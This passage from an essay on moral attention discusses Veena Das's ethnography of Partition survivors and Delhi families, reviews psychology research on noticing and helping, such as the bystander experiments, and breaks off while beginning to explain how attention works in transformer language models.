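Das used Cavell's ideas to think about people she had known for years, whereas he took most of his examples from plays or made them up. In 1973 she began studying kinship among Punjabi families in Indian cities. Her study centered on ten families in Delhi who had fled Lahore in 1947, when the British divided India and Lahore became part of Pakistan. According to Butalia's *The Other Side of Silence*, about a million people died in this Partition, twelve million had to leave their homes, and seventy-five thousand women were reportedly abducted and raped.

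In *Life and Words*, Das (2007) describes visiting the families intensively for two years and on and off until 1980. She drew up family trees, recorded who gave gifts to whom, and talked with the women in the afternoons after the housework was done. With one exception, she never asked anyone for their story of the Partition. She thinks they would have told her one, but in words with a "frozen slide quality". She learned more from what happened in front of her. A dying woman, for example, asked that her shroud not come from her brother's house. Providing the shroud is a way for a married woman's birth family to acknowledge her as their daughter, so she was refusing that tie. Das took this as a hint of some old betrayal that nobody had ever mentioned. The other relatives persuaded the woman's children to ignore the request.

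### Asha and Manjit

Asha, as Das calls her, lost her husband to typhoid in 1941, when she was twenty. They had no children, and she lost interest in life. Her husband's younger sister "gave" her a son, Suraj, so that she would have someone to care for. Suraj went on living with his own mother but was supposed to look after Asha too when he grew up. Asha stayed with her husband's family in Lahore and felt loved there.

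The Partition ruined the family. Asha's husband's elder sister died in the riots, and nobody would say how. Asha took refuge with her own parents, but she sensed that her brother didn't want the expense of keeping her. For the next four years she moved from one set of relatives to another, working from morning to night to make herself useful. Her in-laws, who had once pitied her, began to hint that her husband had let himself die because he found her plain. Then the sister's widower made sexual advances to her, which she found hard to resist, but he never suggested marriage.

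Asha wrote to a friend of her late husband's in Poona, who found her a wealthy older man, and she married him. Upper-caste widows did not remarry, and both her families swore never to see her again. She had two daughters and a comfortable home and could easily have stayed away, but she kept writing to her late husband's younger sister, who slowly overcame the men's objections. After eight years the family invited her to visit. Asha arrived in new clothes and went straight back to helping with the chores. One day Suraj demanded that she take him out for ice cream. She came out in a colourful sari, and the widower who had once made advances to her remarked that she need not put on the airs of a rich trader's wife. In the carriage, with tears in her eyes, she put her arm round Suraj and told him she had to listen to such things for his sake.

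Das counts this as ethical work. She compares Asha with Antigone, who in Sophocles' play buries her brother against the king's orders and dies for it. Antigone defies the king in a single spectacular act, whereas Asha has to keep visiting people who have hurt her and whom she has hurt, and put up with an insult from a man who has more to be ashamed of than she does. In a later article, Das describes the study of ethics as "tracing the work that goes into making everyday life inhabitable".

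Manjit was barely thirteen at the time of the Partition. Her brother, who went out each day with a gang of young men, left her a packet of poison to swallow if a Muslim mob came to the house. Her parents died in the riots. Abductors took her, the Indian army rescued her, and an uncle soon married her to a much older relative. Few people knew about the abduction, and Das thinks the community protected her by keeping quiet. But her husband suspected she had been raped and taunted her when he was drunk. She told Das, "I stitched up my tongue."

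Manjit's mother-in-law once told her that a woman has nothing to be proud of, because a woman "eats the dung of the man". Manjit replied, "Mother, but we eat bread." Her "we" included women who eat bread but not her mother-in-law, who had just said that women eat dung. The older woman didn't speak to her for two days. Manjit's husband also took out his anger on their eldest son, sending him on errands whenever he sat down to study, so Manjit stole money from her husband to buy the boy's books.

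Later in life Manjit was well off. Das (2021), in *An anthropologist on moral life in a Delhi colony*, describes going with her one winter to see a cousin, Manpreet, who shared one room with her son and his wife. Manjit would have loved to give Manpreet a warm shawl, but there was no festival or wedding to justify it. If she brought shawls for both women, she would seem to flaunt her wealth, especially as she was younger than her cousin. If she brought only one, the daughter-in-law would suspect that Manpreet had been complaining about her. So Manjit brought none. Manpreet insisted on sending out for snacks that she could hardly afford, and her guests ate them, though they talked her out of buying Coca-Cola by saying that Das had diabetes. As they left, Manjit tucked a wad of banknotes into her cousin's blouse while the daughter-in-law wasn't looking.

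Das uses scenes like this to argue that habit can be a kind of moral action. Manjit's tact in eating the snacks seems habitual, but she had clearly thought about the shawl. She had to notice who was older, what day it was, who was quarrelling with whom and who was watching, and then work out what would follow from each possible gift.

### Poisonous knowledge and the descent into the ordinary

"Poisonous knowledge" is Das's term for what Asha had learned about her family and could not unlearn. Asha knew that her brother would not support her for long and that her in-laws had lost their affection for her when they had money troubles. She also knew that she had been tempted by the husband of a dead woman she loved, and that she had made a child feel abandoned. Das distinguishes this from traumatic memory because Asha was aware of what she knew whenever she sat down to eat with her family. She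 had not repressed it, and it did not have to return in a flashback.

Asha's case is awkward for anyone who thinks ethics is mainly a matter of noticing, because she already sees her relatives very accurately, and seeing them more accurately would not help. She has to find a way of living among them with this knowledge. Here Das follows Cavell, who thought that acknowledgment could do what further knowledge couldn't.

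Das describes the way Asha found as a "descent into the ordinary". The survivors Das knew recovered, if they did, by going back to cooking, visiting and raising children among the people and places that catastrophe had damaged, rather than by rising above it through heroism or religious faith, as people might hope to. She uses the same phrase for her own method of paying attention to small events instead of looking for dramatic ones.

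Das doesn't think ordinary life is good in itself. After the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, mobs attacked Sikhs in Delhi, and Das worked with survivors for more than a year. In one neighbourhood, small jealousies and grudges had built up over years between a Hindu street and a Sikh street. These were as much a part of everyday life as Asha's letters, and more powerful political actors turned them into mass killing.

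Not every survivor could return to ordinary life. Shanti, who had lost her husband and sons, used to walk to the park at night, gather sticks into little piles and burn them. Some of her neighbours believed that she was trying to cremate the dead. They may well have understood her, but she eventually killed herself.

Das later spent many years studying illness in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi. A man she knew there, Billu, could not raise enough money in time for his brother's kidney transplant, and the failure haunted him. Fischer (2017) retells the story in *Urban Mahabharata*. A woman in white came to Billu in dreams and called on him to look after his whole village at first, but later only his newborn son. Fischer sees him as painfully learning to limit a responsibility that would have left him and the child deep in debt. Writers on moral attention usually worry that people notice too little,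 but Billu had to stop responding to some of what he saw.

### Why the everyday is hard to see

In "What Does Ordinary Ethics Look Like?", Das asks what "blocks our ability to see the everyday". People overlook it because it is always in front of them, and anthropologists have tended to treat it as the routine between the events worth studying. Some of her colleagues think ethics is easiest to see when the routine breaks down and somebody faces a dilemma. Das replies that this view misses what people do about the dilemma at home over the following years.

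She also argues that we need some picture of everyday life before we can see it at all, and that the picture determines what will look like a threat. If we picture it as marriage and home, the threat is doubt about a spouse's fidelity, which destroys Othello. If we picture it as belonging somewhere without having to think about it, the threat is coming to feel like a ghost in one's own life, as Hamlet does. An observer looking for one of these threats could easily miss the other.

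At a debate in 2013, Das supported the motion "There is no such thing as the good". Afterwards, an audience member asked the speakers to define the good. Das thinks the question can't be answered with a definition, and she uses an example from Wittgenstein to explain why that isn't a problem. If I point across a square and say "Stand roughly there", you know where to go even though I haven't drawn a boundary round the spot. In the same way, people can act on an idea of what is decent without defining or mentioning it, so an anthropologist who collects only a society's moral vocabulary will miss much of its ethics.

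Her best example comes from a Delhi slum. Manju's elder son insisted on marrying a girl from another caste, who ran off with another man two days after the wedding and took the family's jewellery. A year and a half later, the money was gone and the man had left her. Her own parents supported her until she gave birth, then threw her out. One evening Manju found the young woman on the doorstep with her baby daughter. Manju was furious, but after a few hours she let them in because she couldn't bear to think that the mother might have to turn to prostitution and that the baby might grow up to do the same. She told the wider family nothing about the elopement, and the young woman resumed her place as a daughter-in-law.

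Das says it would be misleading to call this a decision. Manju emphasised the pressure she felt when she saw the two of them on her step. Das compares her to Yudhishthira, a king in the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*, who refuses to enter heaven without a stray dog that has attached itself to him. The epic's word for this is noncruelty, which Das takes to mean staying loyal to those we become connected to by chance, whether or not we have any duty to them.

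But Manju also said, "with some ferocity", that she would not have taken the mother back if the baby had been a boy. Das reports the remark but makes little of it. It suggests that Manju did have a reason, to do with what happens to unprotected girls, and that without it she would have left mother and baby outside, which sounds much like a decision. The remark also shows the limits of what she saw, since a baby boy would have been just as hungry.

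What the young woman's parents did is evidence against the middle claim, that moral differences between people lie mostly in what they notice. They had seen the same baby for longer than Manju had, and they presumably knew what could happen to her. Das admits it is very hard to say why some women can do what Manju did and others can't.

### A meal, a coin and a balaclava

Das supports her argument with scenes from other anthropologists' fieldwork. One comes from Clara Han, who worked in a poor neighbourhood of Santiago, Chile. A woman there notices that a neighbour's child is hungry. The child's mother cannot bring herself to ask for food, so the woman gives the child a meal and says nothing about it.

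In her contribution to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Ethics* series, Han describes what she calls a critical moment, when a family's irregular wages don't cover its monthly debt payments. The women try to keep it within the close family, but neighbours look out for signs such as a bruise, a house with its electricity cut off, or a child crying from hunger. They respond so casually that they hardly seem to be responding, which lets the mother keep her dignity. Han describes this skill as a feeling for the right tone, which people develop by living there rather than by following a code, and many of the neighbours have probably run out of money themselves.

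Cavell says that acknowledging something requires doing or revealing something. The neighbour Han describes does something so that she won't have to reveal what she knows. Her attention is very effective, but it can't change the wages or the debt, so the same child may be hungry again next month.

Sylvain Perdigon worked in the Palestinian refugee camps in Tyre, Lebanon. Das retells his account of a woman he calls T., who remembered learning as a small child what poverty was. During Ramadan, neighbours would bring her family clothes, money or meat. Her mother and older brothers politely declined, and T. saw that they could hardly contain their feelings, which frightened her. But she also learned that there were exceptions. Her family could accept even second-hand clothes from Husayn, her brother's best friend, because he was close enough to sleep at their house.

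Nobody seems to have stated a rule, so T. worked it out from who was giving, when and how, and above all from her family's faces. But she couldn't tell whether it was a game or charity when another of her brothers' friends put a coin behind her ear and pretended that it was calling, "Take me, take me!" She searched the faces of her mother and older siblings for a sign and found none. Perhaps they couldn't give her one without showing the young man that they had seen through the game. His way of giving spared the adults embarrassment but left the child to decide by herself. As a grown woman, she still remembered her anxiety.

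The last scene is about a failure of moral perception. Katherine Smith studied a working-class town near Manchester, England, where many residents felt that the authorities favoured Muslims and that Muslims didn't respect local ways. One man told her that people there like to see the face of the person they're speaking to. Others said that Muslims didn't share their sense of humour. Friends in the town show their friendship partly by trading insults, and anyone who takes offence has failed a kind of test.

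A young man called Aaron was angry that the politician Jack Straw had apologised for saying he felt uncomfortable talking to women in face veils. So every Sunday Aaron wore a balaclava to the local pubs. When the landlords, who had known him for years, told him to take it off or leave, he shouted, "This is my religion!"

Aaron and his friends did notice that they couldn't see a veiled woman's face, which mattered to them because they had learned to rely on faces and jokes to tell who was friendly. But Das points out that women in face veils were unlikely to spend their Sundays in the pub with Aaron. He was defending his way of life against people who were mostly absent, and this kept him from seeing the neighbours he did have. She compares him with the Victorian anthropologist James Frazer, who wrote about ancient rituals in a tone of dread. Wittgenstein objected that Frazer had supplied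 the dread himself, and that kissing a photograph of someone we love is not so different from the rituals. Aaron and his friends might have looked for similar connections between their own habits and their neighbours'.

Aaron might answer that he was making an argument. If the landlords would turn away a man with a covered face, he could say, then it was unfair of the country to require politeness towards a woman with one. It isn't a good argument, because the landlords knew that the balaclava had nothing to do with his religion. Still, he was appealing to the principle of treating like cases alike, though he was wrong about which cases were alike. Das leaves this out when she describes him as a man in flight from everyday life.

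### How good is the evidence?

Anthropologists who do long fieldwork can learn things that people won't or can't tell a stranger with a questionnaire. Perdigon knew in detail how little money the families in Tyre had, but when he asked about poverty, they said that they weren't poor and told him, "For us it is otherwise." A survey would have recorded only the denial, but Perdigon could connect it with T.'s memories of gifts and of her family's faces. Asha's family answered questions about the sister who had died in the riots with "She died in that time." Das could tell what this left out because she had also seen photographs of the woman with the family on happy occasions. The photographs usually prompted stories about the occasion, but nobody ever mentioned that she was now missing.

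Official figures can also be wrong in ways that only someone who knows the people involved will discover. Fischer describes Meena, a woman in Delhi who completed several courses of treatment for tuberculosis. The clinic declared her cured after each one, so she appears in the statistics as several cures, although she died of the disease.

Das also does quantitative research. Fischer reports that her team in Delhi surveyed 300 households about their illnesses, every week for about four months and then monthly, and that fewer than one in a hundred refused. The team also sent 22 people, trained to present the symptoms of three common diseases, on 926 visits to 305 medical practitioners. These methods could show how common poor treatment was. No comparable data show how many people in Santiago would feed a neighbour's child, or how many households like Manju's would have left the door shut. The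 scenes show that such attentiveness exists and what it involves, but not how common it is.

Ethnographers also choose which scenes to describe. Das's colleague Cheryl Mattingly wrote about African American families caring for gravely ill children, and Das criticizes her for concentrating on parents who rose to the challenge and saying less about relatives who were "not up to the task". A similar criticism could apply to Das, whose best-known subjects, Asha, Manjit and Manju, all made great sacrifices to keep a family together. The case of a woman who cut off her relatives and was glad she did would test Das's ideas in a way that these cases don't.

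Das's findings also depend on interpretation. She once wrote that the widower's advances had forced Asha into a choice between a secret affair and a scandalous marriage. Fifteen years later she took this back, because "choice" suggested two options that could be weighed on the same scale. Asha had told her that she belonged to her first husband for eternity, and that she and her second were like two sticks that meet in a stormy sea. Das had no new facts and had only come to read the same words differently. Her honesty about this is admirable, but it shows how much an interpretation depends on who makes it. She may have been right the first time, since people often choose between things they can't weigh on one scale, such as emigrating and staying with a sick parent.

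Another anthropologist, Michael Lempert, argues that researchers should record and transcribe conversations, because only then can we see how much effort people put into making an act come across as kind or respectful, and how easily that effort fails. Das answers that she could not have taken a tape recorder to Asha, because Asha was making herself known to a friend and "it mattered" whether she was speaking to a friend or to a machine. Das also suspects that a transcript makes a story told in pieces over several years look more coherent than it was.

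This is a good reason for not recording Asha, but it means nobody else can check Das's account. In *Life and Words*, Das takes several pages to explain one sentence of Asha's, about a brother to whom even two pieces of bread feel heavy. She draws most of her interpretation from her own knowledge of Punjabi family life. She is probably right, but a reader who doesn't know Punjabi families can't tell how much of the meaning is Asha's and how much Das added.

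Even some of the basic facts are uncertain. Suraj was already with Asha at the time of the Partition, so he must have been in his mid-twenties or older when Das began her fieldwork in 1973, yet she describes him as an adolescent when he told her about the ice cream. Perhaps she changed some details to protect the family, or perhaps someone misremembered. Either way, the scene is just as good an illustration, though a weaker record of what happened.

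### When does attention become surveillance?

People can also use close attention to control each other. Das cites Lotte Buch Segal's study of women in Gaza whose husbands are in prison. Neighbours and relatives watch them closely because the women are young, their husbands are away, and any sign of sexual misconduct would count as a betrayal of the Palestinian cause. These watchers may well be as perceptive as the neighbours in Santiago at reading small signs.

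Attention can do harm even when it is well meant. Fischer retells Das's account of a brother and sister in Delhi, Swapan and Vidya, who had opposite complaints about the attention they got at home. Swapan, who failed at school and had violent rages, said, "My problem is that no one takes interest in me." Vidya was a bright girl who insisted on studying in spite of her family. They supervised her so closely that she became withdrawn, and then they took her for psychiatric treatment. She told Das that her father was the one who needed treating, because he had arranged things so that "every one was watching me all the time". He may have believed that he was looking after her.

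What a watcher is looking for affects what they notice and how they respond. The neighbours in Gaza fear that a woman may be disloyal, so they can see a new dress or a late return only as evidence for or against her loyalty. They are unlikely to notice that she is lonely or, if they do, to see it as a reason to help her. The woman in Santiago is also looking for something in particular, but it is something the child needs.

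The watcher also has to decide what to do with what she learns. The neighbour in Santiago keeps it to herself, as did the people who knew about Manjit's abduction. In Gaza, such knowledge can damage a woman's reputation. But the same knowledge can be used to protect someone or to hurt her. Women in Santiago try hard to hide their critical moments, which suggests they can't count on every neighbour to be kind. Discretion can also do harm, because a neighbour who tactfully ignores a bruise may be protecting the man who caused it.

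Finally, the cases differ in whether the person can answer back. T.'s mother could decline a gift. Vidya could say that she wasn't ill, but her family could treat even that as a symptom. Watching people against their will can sometimes be justified. A nurse may have to watch a suicidal patient all night, look for particular signs and report them to a doctor. But she owes the patient a justification, and ought to stop when the danger has passed. The neighbours in Gaza seem unlikely to stop before the husband is released.

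The question also applies to anthropologists, because their work is observing people. Nayanika Mookherjee studied women in Bangladesh whom soldiers or their collaborators had raped during the 1971 war, and whom the state later honoured as war heroines. In 1992, organisers brought some of them before the press at public commemorations, though the women did not fully understand why they were there. Das admires how Mookherjee, by contrast, spent her time in ordinary village conversation, waited until she knew what she could ask, and warded off husbands and friends who pressed the women to tell her everything. In her foreword to Mookherjee's book, Das warns that even so there is "no direct access" to what the women went through. The main difficulty, which tact could not resolve, was that the women wanted people to hear their stories but also wanted nobody to know them.

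## How much of what people do depends on what they notice?

Das's scenes show that people can be very attentive to one another, but they don't show how much of people's conduct depends on that attention. The weak claim, that people must notice before they can act well, is partly about what causes good conduct. The middle claim, that moral differences between people lie mostly in what they notice, is also about how much noticing matters. Psychologists have gathered evidence on both claims since the 1960s, mostly without Murdoch in mind.

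Many of them use a model by the American psychologist James Rest, who in the 1980s divided moral action into four components. He defined the first, moral sensitivity, as awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of the responses available. The others are judging which response is right, being motivated to choose it over other things one wants, and having the strength of character to carry it out. These roughly match noticing, judging, choosing and acting in Samir's case.

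Rest's model includes something like the weak claim, since a person who lacks the first component has nothing to judge. But it doesn't support the middle claim. Samir also had to be awake to help Ruth, but that isn't what set him apart from his colleagues. A necessary step explains most of the difference between people only if they vary much more at that step than at the others.

### Measuring who notices

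In *Moral attentiveness*, Reynolds (2008) designed a questionnaire to measure how much people vary in habitually perceiving and considering moral matters in their own lives. He tested it in five studies with undergraduates, business students and managers. Scores were related to how much moral and immoral behaviour people recalled and reported, whether they recognised moral issues, and how they behaved. Taher, Goutallier and colleagues (2025) report in *The (Un)Happy Moralist?* that later studies found morally attentive employees misbehave less at work and are less likely to withhold information that could help solve a problem.

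One of the twelve items on the questionnaire is "In a typical day, I face several ethical dilemmas." Someone who agrees may be perceptive, or may just call many things dilemmas. Murdoch's virtuous peasant would probably disagree, and so might the woman in Santiago who gave a neighbour's child a meal and said nothing about it. The questionnaire seems to measure how often people think in moral terms, which isn't quite what Murdoch or Das meant by attention.

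Thinking in moral terms also has a downside. Taher and colleagues surveyed 149 students and found that the more morally attentive students ruminated more and did worse on some measures of well-being. They then had 118 people keep a diary for two weeks and found that people ruminated more on days when they were more morally attentive. Murdoch might say that someone who keeps going over a moral problem has stopped looking at the other person and gone back to thinking about themselves.

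Measures of noticing seem to predict behaviour only about as well as measures of other things do, whereas the middle claim implies that they should predict it better. *The association between moral identity and prosocial behavior among college students* reports a survey of 502 students. Their helpful behaviour had a correlation of 0.29 with moral sensitivity and 0.35 with how central being moral was to their sense of who they were. (Zero would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in behaviour that each could account for, about 8% and 12%. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, combined 151 studies and found that moral reasoning had correlations a little above 0.20 with altruism, real-life conduct and resistance to conformity, so none of the three predicts behaviour very well.

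This is weaker evidence against the middle claim than it looks, because a bad measure of noticing will correlate poorly with behaviour even if noticing matters a great deal. The measures also mix noticing with other things. *The relationship between moral sensitivity and prosocial behavior in college students* describes a questionnaire that covers guilt, worry and the wish to see wrongdoers punished, as well as awareness. Somebody could score high because they care a lot, but testing the middle claim requires measuring caring and noticing separately.

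General alertness doesn't appear to be enough. Eliseo (2014), in *Mindfulness and Moral Behavior in the Organization*, expected that people who paid more attention to the present moment would notice more moral issues and therefore behave better, but found only limited evidence for this in four studies. This is less surprising given that close attention to the present can also help people do wrong, as it did for the pickpocket on Joan's train.

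### Seminarians in a hurry

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by staging a situation and watching what people do. In December 1970, Darley and Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and then walk to the next building to record it (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973). About half were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a Samaritan stops to help a wounded man after a priest and a Levite pass him by. The others were going to talk about jobs for seminary students. The experimenters had placed a man in an alley on the way. He was slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, and he coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

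An assistant had told some of the students that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Among the 40 students in the final analysis, 63% of those with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late. The topic of the talk made less difference. Of the students who had just been reading about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. This difference wasn't statistically significant, though an experiment with so few people could easily miss a real effect. It is still unclear how much moral reminders affect behaviour. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, describes the evidence as mixed.

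About half of the late students who walked past the man without helping had noticed that he might need help. The experimenters scored each student from 0 to 5. A student got 0 for failing to notice that the man might need help, 1 for noticing but not offering any, and more for various kinds of help. The published percentages combine the zeros and ones, but the average scores can be used to separate them roughly. Ten students were late and one of them helped. The average scores for the ten are possible only if three to five of the other nine scored 1 and four to six scored 0.

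The other half did see him. Afterwards almost all the students who had been in a hurry mentioned him as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help, and Darley and Batson think that many hadn't realised this while they were in the alley. This is the best evidence here for the weak claim, since these students were training for the ministry and presumably had nothing against helping the sick. But the experimenters had to rely partly on what students told them later, and it is more comfortable to say you didn't realise a man needed help than to admit you left him there. Cavell would suspect that some of them were avoiding the man.

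Those who had noticed the man in the doorway often arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson don't think they were callous. The experimenter was waiting for them, and they had to choose between helping him and helping the man. They were aware of both men's needs, and noticing more would not have helped them decide whose came first.

The students who stopped also differed in how well they paid attention to the man. He told them that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Some accepted this. Others refused to leave, insisted on taking him for coffee, or told him about the strength he could find in Christ, while he grew more and more worried that the next student would turn up. Students with strictly orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on helping like this, and those who thought of religion as an open-ended search were more likely to listen to what he said he needed. Only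 16 students helped, so this pattern may be due to chance. But how the students helped is closer to what Murdoch cared about than whether they stopped, because the most persistent helpers had noticed a man in need and then attended mostly to their own idea of him.

The main result doesn't fit the middle claim very well, even if hurry works entirely by making people notice less. The experimenters decided at random who would be late, so the gap between 63% and 10% reflects a difference in circumstances, not in the students' moral character. People may still have lasting moral differences. Bollich (2015) analysed recordings of people's daily lives and found that some consistently did things like showing sympathy and gratitude more often than others. But the recordings captured only what people said, so we can't tell from them whether the less sympathetic ones had failed to notice that anybody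 was upset.

### Smoke, a seizure and other people

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. Later research has cast doubt on this account, as Philpot, Liebst and colleagues point out in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), but the reports prompted John Darley and Bibb Latané to ask why bystanders don't step in. They argued that a bystander has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, feel responsible, know what to do, and then do it. Two of their experiments, published in 1968, show people failing at different steps.

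In one experiment, students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. Of those who were alone, 75% went to report it. Of those sitting with two strangers who had secretly been told to ignore it, only 10% did. Most of the students who were alone noticed the smoke within five seconds, compared with about a quarter of those in company, perhaps because it is rude to stare around a room full of strangers. But the smoke soon became impossible to miss, and those who stayed told the experimenters that it was probably steam or something from the air conditioning. They had noticed the smoke but didn't see it as an emergency, largely because they also noticed that nobody else looked worried.

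In the other experiment, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. The voice was a recording. When students believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% when they believed that one other person was listening, and to 31% when they believed that four others were. They couldn't see each other, so they couldn't have been misled by calm faces. When an experimenter came in, many of those who had done nothing were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right.

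These students had noticed the seizure, most of them understood that it was serious, and they clearly cared. But they didn't feel that getting help was up to them in particular, since somebody else might already have gone for it. McDowell might say of them, as he would of the lazy passenger, that they failed to see the situation as calling on them, but it is more informative to say that they noticed and didn't act. A rule such as "always report it, even if someone else may have" might have helped them more than better attention.

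### Fights on camera

Staged emergencies usually involve one bystander or a handful, and experimenters can't ethically stage a real assault. Philpot and colleagues instead studied security camera footage from the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. From 1,225 clips, they kept 219 that showed a conflict clearly from start to finish. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. They counted a bystander as intervening for trying to calm the conflict, for example by holding an aggressor back or stepping between the two people, or for comforting or helping a victim.

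At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and the rate did not differ significantly between the cities. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%. Latané and Darley could still be right, because any one person may be less likely to help in a crowd even though a larger crowd contains more people who might. Philpot and colleagues say their study did not test this possibility.

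The 90.9% figure may be somewhat too high for streets in general, since the cameras covered areas full of bars and their operators usually began recording when they saw signs of aggression. It may also be too low, because the footage had no sound and so missed anyone who only shouted at the fighters to stop. Studies that relied on police files or on observers in bars had found lower rates, from about 11% to 74%, but those sources easily miss small interventions, such as a hand on someone's shoulder.

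The study provides less evidence about noticing. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and fewer than four of them intervened. The coders counted people who were paying attention to the conflict, so more than three quarters of those who had noticed it did nothing that the coders could see. It would be unfair to conclude that most of them failed morally, because once three people are pulling two men apart, a fourth may just get in the way. Others may have been afraid, although Liebst (2020), in *Cross-national CCTV footage shows low victimization risk for bystander interveners*, reports that people who step in rarely become victims themselves.

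A street fight is hard to overlook or misread. A 2011 meta-analysis by the psychologist Peter Fischer and his colleagues, cited by Philpot and colleagues, found that the presence of others holds people back less when a situation looks dangerous. So these conflicts may show how people behave when noticing is easy, but they can't show how many of the same bystanders would have noticed Ruth.

### Several times a day

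Emergencies are also rare, and defenders of ordinary ethics say that most of ethical life is nothing like them. Hofmann and colleagues (2014) studied ordinary ethical life in *Morality in everyday life*. They signaled the phones of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, people reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour and, if so, described it.

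People reported such an event in 28.9% of the 13,240 responses. At that rate, about three and a half of the twelve hours between nine in the morning and nine at night would include a moral event. About half of the events concerned caring for people or harming them. Fairness and honesty came next, at 14% and 13%. Hofmann and colleagues did not measure how serious the events were, but most must have been fairly small, since few people come across a slumped stranger or a street fight several times a day. These findings are good support for Das and Lambek, at least on how often ethics comes up in ordinary life.

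However, people could report only the moral events they had noticed, so we can't treat 28.9% as the frequency of such events. After the meeting, Samir would have reported what happened to Ruth, while his five colleagues would have pressed "none of the above". The true frequency could be much higher, though it could also be lower if being asked about morality five times a day leads people to see moral events where there are none. If one person reports twice as many events as another, we also can't tell whether she notices more of them or encounters more.

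The study also found that people who had done something good were more likely than average to do something bad later the same day, perhaps because they felt they had earned it. Their behaviour probably changed without a change in what they noticed, since doing a good deed in the morning seems unlikely to stop people noticing others' needs by the afternoon, but nobody measured this.

### Do moral words stand out?

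Other researchers have tested whether moral things are easier to see. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, flashed strings of letters on a screen so briefly that people could barely see them, and asked whether each one was a word. In three experiments, people recognised moral words more often than non-moral words of the same length and frequency. The effect disappeared when the words appeared for long enough to read easily or too briefly to see at all. Gantman and Van Bavel concluded that moral concerns can affect what people become aware of.

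In *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, Firestone and Scholl (2015) argued that the effect comes from memory. Moral words are related to one another, so reading "crime" makes it easier to recognise "guilt" a moment later. The non-moral words in the original experiments were unrelated to one another, so they had no such advantage. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about clothing and found the same effect, although people presumably have no special sensitivity to clothing. Firestone and Scholl (2016) later disputed many other experimental claims that people's thoughts and desires change what they see.

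Gantman and Van Bavel replied that memory obviously plays some part, since nobody could recognise the word "kill" without it, but that the importance of morality to people could also contribute to the result. They may be right, but the clothing words show that the original result can be explained without morality's importance.

More recent studies have measured electrical activity in the brain. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports a stronger early response to morally charged words and interprets it as a sign of pop-out. But a stronger response doesn't show that the words were easier to see, and it is hard to find moral words or stories that differ from neutral ones only in being moral. *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification* acknowledges that its stories about immoral behaviour were probably also more negative or more unusual than its neutral ones. For now, the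 evidence that people literally see moral words better is weak.

Even a clear result would not have told us much about Joan or Samir, because people who read the word "cruel" on a screen don't have to do the hard part, which is recognising that something is cruel. A more relevant finding comes from *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, in which moral words produced a stronger early response than neutral words only in people who placed more weight on harm and care. If this holds outside the laboratory, people may notice some things because they already care about them, as Samir may have done. Differences in noticing would then often result from differences in values.

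### Which claims does the evidence support?

The experiments support the weak claim fairly well. At least some of the hurried seminarians would probably have helped if they had realised in time that the man might be ill, and the students in the smoky room had little reason to raise the alarm once they had taken the smoke for steam. But none of the experiments included a better test, which would be to have somebody point out to half of the seminarians that the man looked unwell. If many more of them then stopped, it would show that the others had walked on because they hadn't noticed.

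The middle claim has much less support. The seizure experiment shows that people can notice, understand and care about the same thing and still act differently. Circumstances such as being late make a large difference to whether people help, and the questionnaire results don't suggest that noticing matters more than values do. But most of these experiments used events that were hard to miss, such as smoke filling a room, so noticing was bound to matter less than it would with a colleague who has gone quiet. Murdoch and Das were mainly thinking of cases like the colleague. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to put the same people in many situations that are easy to miss, record what each person noticed at the time, and separately measure how much they cared and how much they feared the consequences. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that what people do depends partly,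 rather than largely, on what they notice.

No behavioural study can test the strong claim, that how a person attends is good or bad in itself even if no act changes, because the claim is about differences that don't show in behaviour. Measuring people's feelings can reveal some of these differences. Hofmann and his colleagues found that religious and nonreligious people reported doing good and bad deeds about equally often, and independent judges rated the deeds as equally right or wrong. But the religious people felt more guilt and disgust about their bad deeds and more pride and gratitude about their good ones. Such data can't show whether it is better to feel guilty than to feel nothing, because that is a moral question.

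Psychologists could still check one of the intuitions behind the strong claim. They could describe the Samir who enjoys Ruth's silence to a large group, convince half of them that he will never be unkind to her, and see how many still disapprove.

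## Is the attention mechanism in a language model anything like moral attention?

People can respond only to what they have perceived, and in some sense the same must be true of the AI systems that now give them advice. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a calculation called attention, which determines how much each part of a text influences the model's processing of another part. A few writers have proposed building Murdoch's loving attention into this mechanism.

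### From words to weights

A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of a text is. It first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In "Ruth fell silent", each word might be one token. The model replaces each token with a *vector*, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most language models now use. Its basic version used vectors of 512 numbers.

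At first, the word "fell" has the same vector whether Ruth fell silent or fell downstairs. Attention lets the model take the other words into account. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned grids of numbers to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what kind of information would be useful at this point in the text, the key represents what kind a token has to offer, and the value is the information that gets passed on. The formula is:

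softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

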